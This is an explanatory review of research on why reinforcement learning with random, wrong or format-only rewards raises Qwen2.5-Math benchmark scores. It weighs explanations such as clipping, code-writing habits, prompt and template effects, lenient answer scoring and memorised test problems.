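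Shao and colleagues also tried reward probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1%, and the score still rose by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, on average about one of the 1,024 rollouts in a training step is rewarded. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 for the same question −0.26 each, and the other 63 questions usually have no effect. Training then consists largely of reinforcing one arbitrary solution per step. When the probability was 0, all advantages were 0 and the model did not change.

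GRPO reinforces the rollouts that win the coin toss and penalizes those that lose it. Most of the model's solutions are right, so most rollouts in both groups are right. The model's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself explain why random rewards help.

Most other models did not benefit. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did, gaining 4.9 points on AMC, but it began to improve only after 100 steps. Shao and colleagues report that the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models made clear gains on MATH-500 and AMC with every reward except the random one. OLMo models hardly changed, and Llama models gained little or got worse.

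### Code that no computer runs

To explain why Qwen2.5-Math was different, Shao and colleagues compared the models' solutions. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it. The researchers use the term "code reasoning" for writing a program and then writing out its predicted output. For example, when asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the model wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969 and correctly concluded that the distance is 3√13.

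In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, made-up program output severely reduced accuracy. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60.9% of the answers with code were right, compared with 28.0% of those without. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the latter, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.) During training with coin-toss rewards, the share of answers with code rose gradually to 95.6%. With correct rewards, it also rose at first, but later fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

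By a rough calculation, the rise in the share of code to 95.6% could explain about half of the 21.4-point gain. If accuracy had stayed at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it, the score would have reached 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0, or about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points. The rest would have to come from better answers within each style, or from questions that suit code unusually well.

Shao and colleagues then encouraged code directly, without any training, by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python." The last column of the table shows how this changed the MATH-500 score.

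| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change with Python opening, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

They also trained models by rewarding any output that contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code, and the Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the fixed opening. Other models improved little.

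To suppress code, Shao and colleagues changed rewards other than the coin toss so that an output earned a reward only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". The format reward then stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The gain from wrong labels stayed the same on MATH-500 but shrank on AMC and AIME. Correct rewards still worked. They did not try this with coin-toss rewards, so they have no direct evidence that the coin-toss gain depends on code. Such a test would also be hard to interpret, because a coin toss that rewards only answers without code is no longer random.

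Habits other than writing code can also raise the score. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and answers with code often avoid this. Rewarding outputs in which no string occurs more than ten times improved these models too. Shao and colleagues therefore interpret the gain from coin-toss rewards as a change in how the models use existing habits, which need not involve any new reasoning skill. They recommend using coin-toss rewards as a control when testing new training methods.

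### How clipping could favour likely tokens

Rewards assigned by coin toss can strengthen a habit, even though a rollout's advantage averages 0 whatever the rollout contains. Without clipping, the average update would also be 0.

Shao and colleagues propose that clipping creates a direction. The rule switches off positive advantages once a token's probability ratio ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and negative ones once ρ falls below 1 − ε. Let μ be the probability of a positive advantage times the average size of positive advantages. Since all advantages average 0, the negative ones contribute −μ. If ρ does not depend on the rollout's own coin toss, the average push on ρ is

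$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

When random updates move a token's probability outside the clipping range, only positive advantages still act on it if it is below the range, and only negative ones if it is above. Clipping therefore pulls the probability back toward the range in both cases.

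For likely tokens, however, the upper limit of this range can't be reached. With ε = 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can't exceed 1, so clipping can only pull it up. The same is true of every token with an old probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. By contrast, a token with an old probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and random updates can easily cross both. Shao and colleagues conclude that likely tokens drift upwards and that this strengthens the habits a model already has. The dominant habit in both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B is writing code, which helps the first model but goes with lower accuracy in the second.

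The derivation gives the direction of the drift but not its size. The upward pull acts only after a likely token has lost a fifth of its probability within a single training step, which may happen very rarely.

### Training without clipping

Clipping can take effect only if training makes several updates on the same batch of rollouts, because ρ is 1 at the first update. Shao and colleagues normally made eight. They removed clipping in three ways: by deleting the rule, by combining the eight updates into one, and by sampling only enough rollouts for one update. Runs with different random seeds improved consistently with clipping, and the average probability of the sampled tokens rose. When clipping was removed, that probability stayed about the same and the runs no longer improved on average.

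These comparisons have weaknesses. The two versions with a single update per batch made only an eighth as many updates in total. When the researchers removed the clipping rule but kept all eight updates per batch, the results varied widely and some runs still reached high accuracy, so clipping was not necessary for every gain.

In December 2025, Chen and colleagues reported the opposite pattern. They used the same model, data and main settings, but runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with clipping got worse. With stricter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1, some runs failed, and the successful ones reached about 70% regardless of the limit. Chen and colleagues say the prompts differed because Shao and colleagues left out the instruction to put the answer in a box. But the prompt Shao and colleagues report using includes this instruction, so the cause of the disagreement is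 unclear.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often clipping took effect. It never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and the average was about 0.1%. From this they derived a bound on its influence. Let N be the sum of ρA over all tokens in an output, which is what training would use without clipping, and let C be the total correction from the upper limit. For outputs of 4,096 tokens and groups of 16, they find

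$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|N|}{\mathbb{E}\,|C|} \ge 17$$

They conclude that clipping is too weak to provide a useful learning signal. This does not quite follow, because the bound compares absolute sizes. Under a coin toss, N is positive as often as negative, so it mostly cancels over many updates, whereas a small correction in a constant direction would add up. Over n updates, the sum of the N terms grows like √n and the sum of the corrections like n. A correction 17 times smaller than N could therefore catch up after about 17², or roughly 290, updates, and a run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400. The real correction may be much smaller than the bound allows, and its direction may vary, but the bound alone cannot rule out Shao and colleagues' explanation.

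The repeated runs without clipping are better evidence against the clipping explanation, as are the measurements of entropy, which describes how varied a model's outputs are. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, so clipping does concentrate the model on likely outputs, as Shao and colleagues argued. But scores sometimes rose along with entropy, and on harder training problems they failed to improve even as entropy fell. More predictable outputs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for higher scores. Shao and colleagues nevertheless present clipping as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision, whereas they had left the exact mechanism to future work in the original abstract.

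According to Chen and colleagues, *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, a 2025 blog post by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, reported that coin-toss rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it. The post attributed the published gains to quirks of the algorithms and of the evaluation. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used a different set-up, in which they trained on the MATH dataset, limited outputs to 1,024 tokens, halved the batch size and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

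The learning rate could matter a lot. If the updates amount to a random walk, steps one fifth as long require 25 times as many updates to cover the same distance, compared with only five times as many if the updates all push in the same direction. The result of Oertell and colleagues is therefore compatible with gains from random movement, but it also shows how much such gains can depend on the settings.

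### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that coin-toss rewards help models that are already good at the training problems. Their main example is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the updates became extremely large and the score collapsed. With clipping, the model improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B had. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

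Another experiment used harder training problems, taken from old AIME exams. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed little meaningful improvement over 20 passes through the data. The distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B improved early in training, so being a Llama model does not rule out a gain. But models like the distilled Llama write long solutions, and its score may have risen because it finished more of them within the 8,192-token limit.

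To explain the role of strength, Chen and colleagues calculate how much a coin toss disturbs the rewards in a group. Suppose n of G rollouts are correct. With correct rewards, the differences between the correct rollouts' rewards and the group mean add up to n(G − n)/G. Random rewards produce a different total, and Chen and colleagues call the shortfall the damage. Its mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n\,(G-n)}{4G}$$

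With eight correct rollouts out of 16, the average damage is 4 and the variance is 1. With 14 correct, they fall to 1.75 and about 0.44. This fits the observation that training curves fluctuate less for strong models.

The damage calculation does not explain why the score rises. The average damage equals the total that correct rewards would have produced, so on average coin tosses push the model neither towards correct solutions nor away from them, however strong it is. The formulas are also symmetric, giving the same values for two correct rollouts as for 14. Chen and colleagues prove that, once more than half the rollouts are correct, rewarded mistakes account for a shrinking share of the damage, but this still concerns what the model loses, and any gain must come from another source.

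### Same rollouts, different models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested whether the quality of the rollouts determines the result. They used two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. One was saved at the end of the main pretraining and the other shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected data, including grade-school mathematics.

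The researchers sampled rollouts from each checkpoint, assigned the rewards by coin toss, and trained both checkpoints on the same rollouts and rewards. They ran each combination of trained checkpoint and rollout source 16 times, with 500 updates per run. The test was 200 newly generated arithmetic word problems.

| Source of rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Best final score | Mean gain, in points |
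|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | +0.6 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | +4.5 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | +2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | +13.7 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets of rollouts. The damage that Chen and colleagues describe cannot explain this difference, because it depends only on the rollouts and the rewards, which were identical within each pair. That damage might still help explain why both checkpoints gained more on average from the better rollouts. However, Chen and colleagues analysed models that learn from their own rollouts rather than from a fixed set.

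The best runs give a misleading picture of the typical result. In the second row, the 16 gains total 72 points, of which 66.5 come from the best run. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. Choosing the best run also requires the test answers, so this step uses information about correctness even though training did not. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing among eight runs can add at most three bits of such information, but they note that even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a poor one.

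### Questions made of random tokens

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues used an OLMo 2 checkpoint from later in mid-training, which scored 20.5%, and replaced every training question with random tokens. In one version, they kept the instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and give the final answer on a marked line. In the other, they made the whole prompt random.

Each version was run 32 times with coin-toss rewards. With the instruction, the best run ended at 68.5%. Without it, every run stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. In some runs, then, the model became much better at arithmetic even though its training included no real problems and no informative rewards.

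Training gave the model no problems to solve, so it probably changed how the model responds to requests for mathematics in general. The researchers limited answers to 96 tokens in both training and testing, so learning to write shorter solutions could have helped. A better answer format is a less likely cause, because the scoring program also accepted answers that were not on the marked line. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already give, and they suggest measuring pass@k to find out.

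The topic of the training questions also seems to matter when the questions are real. Mao and colleagues cite Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen2.5-Math with random rewards on ordinary chatbot requests. The model improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC, although it had improved when trained on math questions.

### Three stages, and how reliable they are

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for the performance that further training can bring out of a model. For a starting model θ₀ and a training budget B, they define it as

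$$\mathrm{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

where 𝒜 ranges over the permitted training procedures, J is the test score and the expectation is over the random draws in training. If the permitted procedures use no information about correctness, the average gain from coin-toss rewards gives a lower limit on how much the model can improve without such information.

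They applied this to 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and described three stages. Early in pretraining, the model was "dormant": after 34 billion tokens, correct rewards raised its arithmetic score by 0.4 points on average and random ones by 0.5. By the end of pretraining, at about 3.9 trillion tokens, it was "receptive", gaining 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, it was "autodidactic", or self-taught. Random rewards then raised its score by 26.8 points on average, mostly because of four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

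The step from the first stage to the second is large and clear, but the third stage is much less stable. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The definition of reachability uses an expected score, so the mean gain is the relevant measure. By that measure, most mid-training checkpoints gained little or got worse.

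The pattern also varies between tasks and models. On programming exercises, correct and random rewards began to work at the same time, so there was no separate receptive stage. OLMo 3 7B first showed large gains from random rewards later in mid-training than OLMo 2 did, and the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B never showed them.

### Which explanations survive

*Reasoning or Memorization?* and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) propose another explanation, that training leads the model to recall memorised answers to test problems. The table lists this explanation with the others.

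| Explanation of the gain | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping favours likely behaviour | Clipping lowers entropy; one group found no average gain without it | Another group often found gains without it |
| The model writes more code | A Python opening or reward raises Qwen2.5-Math's scores | OLMo 2 7B wrote no code but had some large gains |
| Strong models suffer less damage | Weaker models and harder training problems bring smaller gains | Identical rollouts and rewards had different effects on two checkpoints |
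| Memorised answers | Gains shrink on AIME 2025 | Some runs gained on newly generated problems |
| The starting model and the prompt | Identical rollouts; random-token questions | None so far, but it does not describe a mechanism |

Clipping and code may still contribute to the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but neither can be the general cause. No test rules out the last explanation, partly because it is a weaker claim. It identifies two factors that affect the result but not how updates that average zero can raise a score.

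Mao and colleagues offer a possible answer in an appendix. For a smooth measure f of the model's behaviour, small random updates change its average by about

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta f] \approx \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\,C)$$

where η is the learning rate, H contains the second derivatives of f, and C is the covariance of the updates. The average change therefore depends on curvature. If a step in one direction raises accuracy by 10 points and the opposite step lowers it by 2, random steps raise it by 4 on average. The sign can also be negative, and Mao and colleagues caution that measured accuracy is not generally smooth, so the formula is only a guide.

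Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have started in such a favourable position. When Shao and colleagues prompted the untrained model with meaningless Latin filler text, it scored 68.8%, compared with 49.4% with the standard prompt and about 71% after coin-toss training. Much better behaviour was evidently easy to reach, so there was more to gain than to lose from random changes. This would also explain why gains vary so much between runs and are rare in models without an easily reached improvement. This explanation is inferred from the two sets of results, and no one has tested it directly.

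### Why did training collapse at a flip rate of 50%?

Assigning rewards by coin toss and flipping correct rewards 50% of the time both remove, on average, all information about correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points with coin-toss rewards, but the Qwen2.5-7B run of Lv and colleagues collapsed at the 50% flip rate. The two experiments differ in several respects, including the model.

| | Coin toss (Shao and colleagues) | 50% flips (Lv and colleagues) |
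|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| MATH-500 score before training | 49.4% | About 5% |
| Algorithm | GRPO | PPO with a critic |
| Rollouts per question | 16 | 4 |
| Noise | Separate for each rollout | Shared by all rollouts for a question |
| Repeated runs | Several random seeds | None mentioned |

The choice of model explains part of the conflict. Shao and colleagues also found no clear gain from random rewards for Qwen2.5-7B. That model wrote code in 92.2% of its answers and was less accurate when it did, so reinforcing its usual behavior would not help. The two models also started from very different scores because of the prompts and answer formats, although Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same Qwen2.5-7B under their own prompt.

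The model's accuracy wanders much faster when one coin toss decides whether to flip all of a question's rewards than when each rollout gets its own toss. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct. A shared toss moves both correct rollouts in one direction and both wrong ones in the other. Separate tosses often cancel out within each pair, so their typical push towards or away from correct answers is only half as strong. With eight correct rollouts out of 16, it is a quarter as strong.

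GRPO also protects features that all the rollouts for a question share. The rollouts' advantages add up to 0, so training does little overall to reinforce or penalize a feature common to all 16, such as readable English. PPO's advantages don't have to add up to 0, so shared flips can penalize these features too, which may also have hurt the Llama run at a flip rate of 30%.

GRPO does not guarantee stability, however. Plesner and colleagues used GRPO with flips shared by all rollouts, and some of their coding runs also collapsed at a 50% flip rate. Chance may also explain some of the contrast, since Chen and colleagues saw both gains and losses among runs with identical settings. Separating these causes would require training Qwen2.5-7B several times with each algorithm, using shared flips in some runs and separate coin tosses in others.

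## Answer format and memorised test problems

The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored about 5% on MATH-500 in the set-up of Lv and colleagues and 41.6% in that of Shao and colleagues. Much of a rise that begins at 5% may therefore have little to do with mathematics. The score can also rise if the model remembers the test problems, which were public before Qwen2.5 appeared.

### The starting score

A chat template adds markers around the question to show where the user's message ends and a conversational model's reply begins. A base model has learned to continue ordinary text, so these markers are unfamiliar to it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* compares MATH-500 scores with and without the template. The models always chose the most likely next token and could write up to 4,096 tokens, the same limit Lv and colleagues set in training.

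| Model | Without template | With template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 43.6% | 38.8% |

The template costs Qwen2.5-7B almost 28 points but makes hardly any difference to its Instruct version, which has practised with such markers.

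These scores give a rough estimate of how much of the rise reported by Lv and colleagues needed no new ability. With 40% of rewards flipped, their model went from about 5% to 72.02%, a rise of 67 points. The untrained model reaches 40.0% with the unhelpful template, which accounts for 35 of those points, and 67.6% without it, which accounts for nearly 63. So between about half and nine tenths of the rise could come from answering in the required form, stopping in time and working in a more familiar style. This is only an estimate of what was possible, because the trained model may not have solved the same problems as the untrained one.

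The choice of baseline also changes the comparison between rewards.

| Reward | Peak score | Gain over 5% | Share of the clean gain | Gain over 67.6% | Share of the clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75.85% | 70.9 | 100% | 8.3 | 100% |
| 40% flipped | 72.02% | 67.0 | 95% | 4.4 | 54% |
| Phrases only | 70.21% | 65.2 | 92% | 2.6 | 32% |

If gains are measured from the starting score of 5%, the three rewards look almost equivalent. If they are measured from 67.6%, flipping 40% of the rewards loses nearly half of the gain, and the phrase reward loses two thirds. The last column is very uncertain because a score near 70% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points, the peaks are the best of many measurements, and the two groups used different scoring programs. Still, the claim that noise hardly matters depends heavily on the low starting score.

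Lv and colleagues do not explain the 5%. The model may have written correct answers outside the box, kept writing until it reached the length limit, or reasoned badly because the prompt was unfamiliar. Their prompt asked for thoughts and a final answer in separate marked sections, so the model could get the format wrong in several ways. Rescoring the same outputs with a more lenient program would show how much each problem contributed.

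### Correct answers that the scoring program misses

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) applies this kind of check to other models. It compares base models with publicly released versions trained further on outcome rewards, and scores the same outputs with two programs. The first comes from public code and in many cases looks for the answer in a box first, or only there. The second also accepts answers stated in plain text.

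Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version both correctly choose option B on a question about a runner's average speed. The original model names the option in a sentence, while the trained model puts it in a box, so a program that reads only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, this kind of program measures a gain of 30.6 points from training. A more lenient program that also accepts unboxed answers measures a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs.

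If g_rep is the gain that the public program reports and g_fix is the gain under the lenient one, the share due to format is

$$\frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

Across four pairs of models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the reported gain averaged 22.5 points, but the gain measured with the lenient program averaged 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the reported gain. When Lyu had language models read a sample of the responses in place of the lenient program, the share was 77%. It was still 79% when the prompt explicitly asked for a box. For a larger pair of 32-billion-parameter models from another training recipe, almost none of the gain was due to format.

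These figures do not carry over to MATH-500. On both MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the answers that the lenient program could read were boxed before and after training, and programs that read only boxes measured almost the same gain as the lenient one. Qwen models evidently tend to box their answers to mathematics problems. Missing boxes therefore probably do not explain most of the 28 points that Qwen2.5-7B loses with the chat template. Unfinished outputs and poorer solutions are more plausible explanations, since Lyu's percentages exclude outputs with no stated answer. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, reached the 2,048-token limit on almost every question.

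The word "format" covers at least two effects. A scoring program may fail to recognise a correct answer, in which case training changes only how the answer is presented. A prompt may also make the model work in a way that produces fewer correct answers. Correcting the second effect improves the solutions, although the model could already produce them under another prompt.

### What a format reward improves

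Shao and colleagues' format reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, almost half of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. On AIME 2024 it raised the score by 10.3 points, two thirds of the 15.3-point gain from correct rewards. The model's standard prompt already asks for a boxed answer, so the reward encourages the model to follow an existing instruction. After Zhu and Kang removed the accidentally correct labels, training with wrong answer keys did no better than training with this format reward.

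Most of the format reward's 13.8-point gain, about half of the usual gain, seems to come from code-like solutions, which became more common along with boxed answers. The reward stopped helping when Shao and colleagues also required outputs not to contain the word "python". Outputs still had to box an answer to earn the reward, so a gain from boxing alone should have remained. This is consistent with Lyu's finding that boxes were rarely missing on MATH-500 before training. A format reward is a useful control because it contains no information about particular answers, but its gain does not measure the effect of formatting alone.

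### Better scores without training

Prompts alone can produce gains of similar size. The Latin filler text mentioned earlier, which comes from a LaTeX command for filling a page, raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. In a blog post, the Spurious Rewards team (Shao and colleagues) reports that this text also beat two prompts that other researchers had used for serious evaluations, and calls such text a "spurious prompt".

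The next table compares the final scores implied by Shao and colleagues' reported gains with three scores of the untrained model: 49.4% with the default prompt, 68.8% with placeholder text and 72.2% without the template.

| Reward in training | Final score | Over default prompt | Over placeholder text | Over no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −5.6 | −9.0 |
| Coin toss | 70.8% | +21.4 | +2.0 | −1.4 |
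| Wrong labels | 73.5% | +24.1 | +4.7 | +1.3 |
| Correct | 78.5% | +29.1 | +9.7 | +6.3 |

Training with random rewards raised the model's score about as much as changing the prompt would have. *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeats the experiment and finds the same, with the apparent gains mostly returning the model to its score without the template. Only correct rewards raised the score clearly above that level. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained models, because they keep the default prompt while the untrained model gets its best one. Choosing the best prompt by its test score also uses the test answers.

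In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, the study with one training example, and three that reward a model's own confidence. In most of them, they found starting scores well below those in Qwen's official releases or in standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a proper evaluation. They listed simple remedies, such as the recommended sampling temperature, a better program for reading answers, equal length limits, and a few worked examples in the prompt to show the expected format.

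Their comparison does not show how the trained models would score under the same evaluation. If those scores rose by as much, the gains would stand. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual outputs so that others can check. But their main argument does not depend on the result. If a different prompt achieves the same score, the score alone is no evidence that training created a new reasoning ability.

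### Can Qwen complete the test problems?

A better prompt might help a model reason or help it recall memorised problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for memorised problems by cutting off each question partway through, letting the model continue, and counting how often it reproduced the missing text exactly. One question asked for how many integers n greater than 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, but the models were not shown the condition about 2²⁴. Qwen2.5-7B filled in that condition and went on to give the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

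The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest exactly from the first 60% of the problem.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is strong evidence of contamination, because no general skill, such as guessing the end of a predictable sentence, lets a model restore half of the problems on an older test and none on a newer one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen3 models show the same pattern. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are relevant to the work of Lv and colleagues, who used that model and tested it on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

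Contamination alone does not explain a gain from training, because the model had already been exposed to the problems before that training. Something must have kept it from recalling them, and the chat template appears to do so. With the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% of the truncated problems correctly, compared with 53.6% without it, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 13.4%, compared with 30.8%. A prompt that interferes with the model's usual way of answering also interferes with recall. If training undoes that effect, part of the improvement on MATH-500 may be recovered memory, and the score cannot be divided neatly between format and memory.

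### Training on fresh arithmetic

The same researchers then built a set of problems that no model could have seen. RandomCalculation consists of arithmetic expressions made from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. The generator picks two shorter expressions and joins them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and it repeats this to reach any length from 1 to 20 steps. There are 1,000 problems of each length. One of the five-step problems is

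$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6}\Big/\Big(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5} - 35^3\Big) + 81^2 \approx 8586.00037$$

Almost no output would match such an answer exactly. With the usual reward of 0 or 1, nearly every group would contain only zeros and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore used a graded reward. For a model's answer a and the true value b, it is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\Big)$$

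where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, an answer of 8600 earns about 0.5, and an answer of 100 earns almost nothing. Since a good approximation is worth half a point, an average reward of 0.5 could mean that the model solves half of the problems or that it comes close on all of them without solving any. The results are therefore hard to compare with accuracy on MATH-500.

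The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on the other 300, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step expressions. They also tried rewards assigned by coin toss and inverted rewards, which replace the original reward r with 1 − r.

| Reward | Result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|
| Correct (graded) | Steady improvement, beyond the untrained model's best of 16 attempts |
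| Coin toss | Unstable, with at most small gains that faded on ten-step problems |
| Inverted | Rapid collapse |

The first result is good evidence of learning, because the trained model's typical answer beat the best of 16 answers from the untrained one. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never did so, even with correct rewards. The collapse under inverted rewards is little evidence either way about contamination, because a reward that favours wrong answers should hurt performance on any problems, including memorised ones, unless something else in the training counteracts it.

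From the run with coin-toss rewards, the key one for the dispute, the researchers conclude that random rewards worked on MATH-500 because of contamination. They rule out Qwen's mathematical strength because a strong model should also have improved on fresh problems. This does not follow, because the experiment changes the training problems, the kind of task and the scoring along with the contamination. Competition problems allow many styles of solution, some far more successful than others, whereas long arithmetic leaves less room for such a choice. A model could already have a useful style for competition problems but not for arithmetic, without having memorised any answers. It would be cleaner to train on the original competition problems and test on new ones of the same kind. AIME 2025 comes close to this, and the small gains that Shao and colleagues report there support the contamination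 account, but 30 problems are too few to measure a moderate effect.

Two further observations in the paper are weaker evidence of memorisation. The model's solutions to MATH-500 changed less during coin-toss training than its solutions to the arithmetic problems. The text overlap between solutions before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 for MATH-500 and about 0.25 for the arithmetic. The researchers interpret this as retrieval from memory, but the arithmetic solutions could also have changed more because a single different digit alters the rest of a long calculation. The researchers also found that the model gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, which clipping would then strengthen. But a model would also give high probabilities to a result it had just worked out, and the doubts about clipping as a cause of the coin-toss gains apply here too.

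### Looking for memory inside the network

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* looks for a mechanism by which training could switch on memorised answers. Its starting point is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = (p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_T)^{-1/T}$$

where p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the answer after the question, p₂ is the probability of the second token after the question and the first token, and so on. While Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong labels, the correct answers to MATH-500 became less surprising to it, but the full text, including the question, became more surprising. In Llama and OLMo models, both measures rose. The researchers take this "perplexity paradox" as a sign that the model was getting worse at modelling language in general while gaining a shortcut to answers it had stored.

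They then searched for the shortcut. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each containing a block called an MLP, which earlier research has linked to stored facts. The researchers copied internal signals from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, and checked when this restored the correct answers. Copying worked well up to layer 20, but its success dropped sharply at layer 21. They propose that layers 18 to 20, the "anchor", trigger retrieval of an answer, and that the layers from 21 onwards, the "adapters", reshape the signal so that the model outputs that answer.

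To test this, they put the untrained model's MLP weights back into parts of the trained model. They then measured accuracy on "leaked" questions, their term for those the model got wrong before training and right afterwards.

| Version of the model | MATH-500, leaked questions | MinervaMath, leaked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Anchor layers reset | 86% | 72% |
| Adapter layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
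| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Resetting the anchor layers removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers the researchers reset. Accuracy also hardly changed on questions that the model had not newly learned to solve.

It is much less clear that they matter because of memory. The definition of a leaked question counts every newly solved problem as memorised, which assumes the point at issue. If the untrained model could not answer these questions, it should score near zero, but it gets 78% of them right in this test, so it was probably just unreliable on many of them. MinervaMath is also a doubtful choice of contaminated benchmark. In the audit described above, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of the benchmark's problems, and even when given 80% of the text, it completed hardly more than Llama did. The researchers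 chose MinervaMath because its score changed a lot during training.

The reverse experiment also went against the theory of a self-contained circuit. When the researchers kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22 and reset everything else, the model scored 46% on the MinervaMath questions, below the untrained model's 50%. The gain must therefore depend partly on other layers.

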